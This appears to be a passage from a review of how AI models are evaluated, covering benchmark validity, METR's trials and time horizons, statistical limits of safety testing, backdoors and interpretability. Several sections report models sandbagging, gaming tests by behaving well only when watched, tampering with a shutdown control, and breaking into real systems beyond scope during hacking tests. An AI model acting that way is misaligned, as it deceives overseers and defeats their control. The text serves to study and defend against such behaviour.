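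Testers can also start from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Another model wrote the earlier replies, however, and Li and colleagues found that its writing left a recognisable trace even after they replaced the last nine messages. Real conversations also rarely include the situations that most worry safety testers, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and a company can't wait for them to arise.

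### Failing on purpose

A model could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The result looks the same as when testers haven't found the right prompt or tools, but better prompts may not help if the model is sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most on tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate weaker ones, and one in which two Claude models appeared to underperform for the sake of a goal they had acquired in training.

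Mahran's main result on sandbagging, from October 2026, is that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Similarly, someone with full colour vision could give a colour-blind person's answers to every question on an eye test if they knew exactly what those answers would be. A colour-blind person couldn't imitate someone with full colour vision, because they would give the same answer for two shades that look identical to them.

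In symbols, let C be the weaker model and B the stronger one. Write P_C(s) for what C can distinguish about an input s, and E for the rule that turns this into C's answer. If B can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can, then some function h converts what B distinguishes into what C distinguishes:

P_C(s) = h(P_B(s)).

B can therefore answer every input as C does, by giving the answer E(h(P_B(s))). An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell the two models apart, whatever the questions are.

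The proof requires a model to always give the same answer to the same input, with any random seed counted as part of the input, so the model can't carry memories from one question to the next. B must also draw every distinction that C draws, the copy must be exact on every input, and nobody may alter B's weights. Even then, the theorem shows only that a suitable rule for B exists. A real model might be unable to work out that rule, because it would have to predict all of the weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones.

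Exact imitation is therefore very hard, and real sandbagging would probably fall short of it. A tester could notice a difference by happening to ask a question that B answers differently from C. But that would show only that B is not C. Some other honest model might give exactly B's answers, so the tester also needs to know how honest weak models normally answer, for example that they usually fail hard questions before easy ones.

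Mahran concludes that we can infer from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability only if we assume that the model is cooperating. This is logically correct, but it applies to people too. A colleague who says they can't speak Finnish could be hiding it perfectly, and we believe them because they have no reason to lie. How seriously to take the same possibility in a model depends on whether there is evidence that it recognises the test, has learned to prefer a low score and can produce a convincing one.

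Testers who have a model's weights can drop one of the theorem's assumptions by changing the model. Mahran describes experiments from 2025 in which Tice and others added random noise to models' weights. Models that were not underperforming scored lower as the noise increased. When the researchers had instructed models to underperform, noise raised the scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. Noise also raised the scores of two models trained to underperform unless they received a password. There is much less evidence about models that underperform without being told or trained to, since it comes from only one model, Mistral Large.

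## Do benchmark results predict performance in real use?

A model that behaves the same way in a test and in real use can still do worse in real use, because the tasks are different. Psychologists call the link between a test score and later performance predictive validity. A university entrance exam has it if students who score higher go on to get better degrees. To check an AI benchmark's predictive validity, researchers have to measure how well models perform tasks for real users and compare the results with the benchmark scores.

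### How a job differs from a test

One difference is the mix of tasks. If wₖ is the share of the work that is of kind k, and pₖ is the model's success rate on that kind, then

success rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. If a team's work is nine parts training-run checks to one part inference coding, weighting the results by that mix gives a success rate of 74%. The opposite mix gives 30%. A single average over a different mix of tasks would give both teams the wrong rate.

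Tests also state their tasks more clearly than people do. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the model must write a faster version of part of a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt names the algorithm, lists the features the model can leave out, mentions that Python treats 1 and True as equal, and sets a target of 5,000 times the original speed. A colleague would more likely write "this is too slow, can you fix it?" and expect the programmer to reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions without being told.

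Performance in real use also depends on the person who writes the request, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. That person can correct a weak answer or fail to make use of a good one. A program usually decides whether a model has passed a test, while at work a colleague or customer decides whether the job is done.

### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how much that last difference matters for SWE-bench Verified. It collected repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 of them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from three of its 12 projects.

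Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's result by that figure:

adjusted rate = (share of tasks with an accepted repair) / 0.68.

A model whose repairs were accepted on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

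METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is about 13 points either way with 47 repairs. Dividing by 55% instead of 68% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 81% would widen it to about 30, so the gap is large in either case.

Some of the rejected repairs did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. Two models with almost the same score would therefore have left a maintainer with different amounts of work.

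METR does not regard the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. All five models are more than a year old.

Cognition has tried to build the maintainers' standard into the benchmark itself. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, presented the first version in June, and version 2.0 followed in October. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, and each spent over 40 hours on every task. They also wrote the marking criteria, some of which are "blocking", meaning that a change that fails one of them gets nothing. In outline,

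task score = 0 if the change fails any blocking criterion; otherwise (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria).

Many criteria cover things that the request doesn't mention. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix both. A careful programmer could find the second bug by reading the code. This differs from the hidden requirements that spoiled some SWE-bench tasks, such as the name `get_annotation`, which no programmer could have found that way. The benchmark's quality depends on how well its builders distinguish these two kinds of requirement. They seem to have put real work into this, since in 80% of the tasks their reference solution differs from the change that the project merged.

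Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A model could score 45.5% by meeting all the blocking criteria on half of the tasks and earning 91% of the available weight on those, so the score isn't the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. To find out how well the score predicts real decisions, maintainers could review the same changes blind, as they did for METR, without using the written criteria.

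### What happens when people use the models?

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Many people had expected AI to save time, because the leading models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

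A simple calculation shows how a useful model can still slow people down. Let T be the time a task takes without AI, c the time spent writing the request and checking the result, and p the chance that the result is good enough to keep. If the developer starts again whenever it isn't, then

average time with AI = c + (1 − p)T.

AI saves a developer time only if c, the time that requests and checking take, is less than pT, where p is the chance that the model produces work the developer can use and T is the time the task takes without AI. For a one-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, the limit is 30 minutes. But if only half of those successes meet the developer's own standard, p is 25% and the limit is 15 minutes. If requests and checking then took 26 minutes, the task would take 71 minutes on average, about 18% longer than without AI, which is close to the slowdown METR measured.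 A benchmark score is at best an estimate of p, and developers also need to know c.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

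METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the developer's time, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no saving. Some developers also refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

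Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers may be inaccurate. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. Most respondents were not in that trial, and value is not the same as speed, but the developers in the trial wrongly believed that AI was saving them time.

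Medicine provides a clearer example of a model that does well alone and badly with people. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, and other researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

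Given the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the people who didn't use them. Some users left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in the final answer. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

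The models in this trial date from 2024, and a newer one might ask about the missing symptoms. But accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when almost nothing changed except who talked to the model. A hospital that wants to offer patients such a model therefore needs to test it with patients.

### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

Benchmark scores can rank models correctly even when they don't show how well each model will perform in use, as Hardt argues from ImageNet. Rankings of language models are less reliable because some models have had more training relevant to the tests than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues gave 61 models the same training on example questions from each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much better from one benchmark to another, which supports the view that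 unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. These rankings are less helpful to someone choosing a model to use without further training, and outsiders can't retrain the strongest models this way.

Cognition gives scores for eight current models on the two latest versions of FrontierCode, which allows a small check of whether results hold from one version to the next. Every score fell on the harder version, by between 9 and 27 points, but 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models stayed in the same order. Three of the four exceptions involve SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth. The gaps between models changed much more than their order. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 19 on version 2.0, so neither lead reliably predicts how much better Opus would be on a company's own code.

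These rankings agree partly because the same company built both versions in much the same way. Evidence from actual work is harder to find. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that people merged into OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Benchmark scores rose over the same period, as one would expect if they measure something useful. But the project also changed in other ways, and changes that would take an engineer longer aren't always more valuable.

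A reliable ranking is enough for a company that has already decided to use a model and only has to pick one. A company still deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how often the model will succeed and how much harm its mistakes will do, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is an attempt to give scores a meaning outside the test. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

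P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t = h, the chance of success is one half. With h = 8 hours and b = 1, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be two hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter. The model also doesn't have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

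*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's figures for November 2026. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

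METR's time horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first developer trial.

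The human times are also uncertain, and for some long tasks METR has only an estimate. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

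The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same amount cancels out. If a horizon grows from 2 to 16 hours in a year, it has doubled three times. If the true times were all 2.3 times as long, it would have grown from 4.6 to 36.8 hours, which is also three doublings. The error doesn't cancel out if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but outsiders can't check this without METR's data.

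A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

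A company also can't assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can handle its 27-hour jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and their lengths are based on how long they take people who are new to the project, more like a freelance contractor than an experienced employee. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That corresponds to a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure, though the two figures may come from different models.

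*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger difference at 80% success, where horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated these models' horizons from an index of many benchmarks instead of using direct measurements, which could account for part of the difference. The way people timed the tasks could also account for part of it. If a newcomer needs three times as long as someone who knows the project, the same task counts as three times longer on METR's scale. That could explain a good part of a ninefold difference but not most of a 33-fold one. The most likely explanation for the rest is that research work inside a company is harder to specify and check than benchmark tasks.

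### Are models falling behind on work that is hard to check?

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found that progress on benchmarks had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

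In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the hard-to-score tasks METR had added to its tests. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

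These positions are compatible, since models can improve on both kinds of work while the gap between them grows. But whether the gap is growing can depend on how it is measured. Suppose success rises from 40% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. The difference between the two rates has grown from 30 points to 50, but their ratio has fallen from 4 to about 2.7. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to checking, and human graders of open-ended work disagree with one another.

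METR's study of maintainers avoids some of these problems because METR compared test results and maintainers' judgments on the same repairs. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, which fits a growing gap. However, the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. So there is good evidence of a gap in coding but only weak evidence that it is growing. Repeating the study with models from late 2026 would directly test whether the gap is growing, at least for software.

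## Can passing tests show that a model is safe?

A company can put up with a coding model that fails one task in five, but the safety failures that matter may happen only once in a thousand or a million uses, so testers often see none. The usual standard error doesn't help them, because it is zero for a perfect score.

A simple rule works better. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this chance is about e⁻³, or 5%, and if p is higher, the chance is lower still. So after n tests with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that

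p < 3/n.

If a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day. The model may be far safer than this, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day, testers would need it to pass 3 million tests in a row. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

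The rule holds only if the grader catches every failure and the tests are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 scenarios make 3,000 tests, but if the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, they count as only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

Safety tests of AI agents are often much smaller than this, because each run takes a long time. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take improper shortcuts to get a job done. In one task, the agent has to save a training run before a cost control shuts it down. It can export the work and ask for more time, or it can tamper with the shutdown control. The test has seven such tasks, each with eight versions, and each version was run three times, for a total of 168 runs per model. The ten models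 took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so not every case broke a rule. By the 3/n rule, even a model with 168 clean runs could take the shortcut up to 1.8% of the time. The real limit is higher, because all 168 runs come from the same seven tasks.

### When tests don't resemble use

The limit from the 3/n rule applies to real use only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use, and they rarely do. In the shortcut study, blocking the official way to finish the job raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. An agent at a company whose official procedures often break down might therefore take shortcuts much more often than the average rate of 5.1%.

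*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong testers can be when they don't know that a trigger is more common in real use than in their tests. A trigger is a feature of the input that sets off harmful behaviour. It is present in a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real uses. L is the extra harm the model does when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody needs to have planted the trigger. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car rarely meets snow in testing, and then someone who lives in a snowy region drives it.

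Now compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. In real use, the unsafe model does more harm on average, by at least δL. Testers who draw m tests at random have a chance of (1 − ε)ᵐ of never meeting the trigger, and in that case both models give them exactly the same answers. They will therefore make the same estimate of the risk for both models. Since the true risks are at least δL apart, the estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the testers use, their expected error on one of the two models is at least

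(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

(The argument above gives δL/2 in place of δL/4, so the testers' position is even a little worse than the formula suggests.)

Suppose the trigger is present in 1 in 10,000 tests and 10% of real uses, and always leads to the worst outcome, so L = 1. With 1,000 tests, the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The unsafe model does harm in 10% of real uses, yet it has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it passes, testers using the 3/n rule would conclude that its failure rate is below 0.3%. That limit is correct for situations like the tests, where the rate is 0.01%, but the rate in real use is more than 30 times the limit.

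The testers need about 3/ε tests, or 30,000, to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. Even then, a single failure would show that the problem exists but not how often users will run into it.

The 3/n rule extends to such differences. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests, so n clean tests put it below 3k/n. In the example k is 1,000, and 1,000 clean tests give a limit of 300%, which rules out no failure rate. With 3 million clean tests the limit would be 0.1%. Testers seldom know k, because they would have to know how people will use the model.

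Failure rates can differ greatly between settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious, which puts the rate at about one case in 120 million records.

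The UK's AI Security Institute saw a much higher rate when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The two counts may use different standards of seriousness, so the rates can't be compared exactly. But anyone relying on the rate across all 481 million records would have expected no such incidents in 43 runs.

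### How much of this is a worst case?

Srivastava's formula describes two models that are as hard to tell apart as possible, and Srivastava notes that ordinary trained models may not be like this. The proof assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of its fault when the trigger is absent, but many real faults would probably show up in milder forms. For example, a model that gives dangerous advice to people in severe distress may also give noticeably poor advice to people who are only a little upset, which a tester could investigate.

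The testers in the formula don't follow anything up, because they draw all their tests at random. Srivastava has a separate result for testers who choose each test in the light of earlier answers. Their expected error on the worst model is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousand times smaller than the limit for random testing. In this proof, a random rule scatters the triggers evenly over all possible inputs, so no way of choosing tests is better than any other. The even scattering also means that triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests, and a model that fails once in 10,000 uses is much less dangerous than one that fails once in ten. The result is no reason to think that a skilled tester would miss a trigger that ordinary users often encounter.

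Cryptography can hide a trigger from skilled testers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a client who pays an outside company to train a model. The company can plant a backdoor, a rule that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. If the client has only black-box access, no feasible amount of testing will uncover the backdoor unless the client can break standard cryptography. Srivastava proves a similar result for triggers that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

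These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts accept but nobody has proved. The proofs give a buyer good reason not to rely on testing alone when the supplier might be dishonest. They are much weaker evidence about accidental faults, because there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a cryptographic lock.

### Aligned, or only well behaved in tests?

Besides how often a model misbehaves, developers usually want to know whether it is aligned, meaning that it reliably follows the aims and rules they intended, including in situations they haven't tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) asks whether behavioural tests can establish this.

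Passing tests cannot show that a model is safe, for the same reason that a model's answers cannot reveal its mechanism. If an aligned model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test are equally likely to produce any given set of results, testers cannot use the results to tell which one they have. A pass shows at most that the model behaves well under the test conditions, which is true of aligned models and also of some models that would behave badly elsewhere.

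If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, adding more tests of the same kind may never reveal this, because the model may recognise those too. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, and it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This took only ordinary training on examples, so such models are easy to make on purpose, but the experiment didn't measure how often they arise by accident.

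Santos-Grueiro says that testing is still informative. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks a new model is 80% likely to be aligned, 15% likely to have a fault that the tests would catch 99% of the time, and 5% likely to behave well only in tests. If the model passes, the chance that it has the detectable fault falls from 15% to 0.2%, and the chance that it is aligned rises to 94%. But the chance that it behaves well only in tests rises slightly, from 5% to 5.9%, because such a model was certain to pass. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the model behaves well only in tests, and repeating the tests won't reduce that risk.

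How worrying this is depends on the 5%, which the developer has to estimate from something other than the test results. Training may reward good behaviour on tests in particular, which is one reason not to set the estimate close to zero. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

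### Searching for failures and extrapolating from them

Testers can do much better than random sampling if they have some idea of what might go wrong. Someone who suspects that a self-driving car has trouble with snow can test it in snow. If an informed guess raises the share of tests containing the trigger from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, testers need about 300 tests instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it. Searching for failures is also more realistic than random sampling when the danger comes from people who want to misuse a model, since they will keep trying different requests until one works.

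A search for failures that finds none doesn't show how often the model will fail in real use. Testers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so their results aren't a sample of real use, and they may miss the inputs that cause failures. A car that does well in hundreds of snow tests could still fail in fog.

Testers can also estimate the chance of failures that are too rare to observe directly. A request might draw a harmful reply only once in a million attempts, so testers who tried it a few times would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Testers with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words, even if the model never produces that reply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how the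 highest such chance in a sample of requests grows as the sample gets larger.

Let q(n) be the chance that the worst of n requests draws a harmful reply. In outline, the method assumes that log(1/q(n)) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10⁸ for the worst of 100 requests and 1 in 10⁶ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 requests, 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million requests would then draw a harmful reply about once in 340 attempts, even though the testers had seen none.

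Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, would emerge across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This addresses the problem of scale, because testers can learn something about a million uses without running 3 million clean tests.

The method still depends on a representative sample of requests, so it doesn't solve the problem of tests that differ from real use. It also requires bad cases to become gradually more common and more severe as the sample grows. If a trigger works like a password, a nearly correct request has no more effect than any other, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The forecasts are therefore more useful for the gradual faults that ordinary training seems likely to produce than for deliberately hidden backdoors.

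### A model that is too weak to do much harm

Passing tests can't establish that a model is safe, so developers combine test results with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Alignment tests support only part of this argument. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models and details of how it trained the new ones.

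The report deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as the kind Srivastava's trigger represents. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the concern about models recognising tests in March, as its main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6.

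Three METR researchers reviewed the August argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

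The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Testers can reasonably argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, without working out its aims. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without being caught is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it aims to do. But it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because failing a test is weaker evidence of inability than passing is of ability. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects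 lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's poor choices in an open-ended research task and partly on information from Anthropic.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also has to be made again for each stronger model. METR relied on such an argument to some extent in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and models have improved a great deal since then. METR examined the danger that AI could speed up its own development in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), for which it had much more access to Anthropic's data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

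## What does examining the model's internals add?

Good test results can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only in tests, or a real ability from a shortcut that works on every test item. An evaluator with white-box access can look inside the model for the difference. They can read the model's activations, as Anthropic did when it looked for signs that Claude recognised tests. They can also change some of the activations partway through a calculation. If the answer changes, those activations affected it. The evaluator can also train the model further, for instance to see whether a few examples bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove.

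### The case for more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. As far as the public knew at the time, companies had mostly given auditors of the leading models only this black-box access. Auditors can find failures this way but can't rule them out, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so they may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter.

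With the weights, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently. Software can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use this to work towards a prompt that produces one. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Auditors can also train the model further, which exposes other risks. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some large models with a small number of harmful examples, so a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may still have the dangerous knowledge.

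Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which means documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has seen the test questions needs the training data more than the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) values black-box access more and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues mainly that querying a system is sure to show an auditor how it would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But the argument is a good reason not to replace tests with inspection, because an odd pattern in the activations matters only if it can affect what the model does. The two papers mostly agree, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

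### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good place to see what inspection can add, because we know the right answers and people have a standard method for finding them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

A single unit in such a network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculation using 30 million "features", only a small number of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then traced which active features had contributed to the answer.

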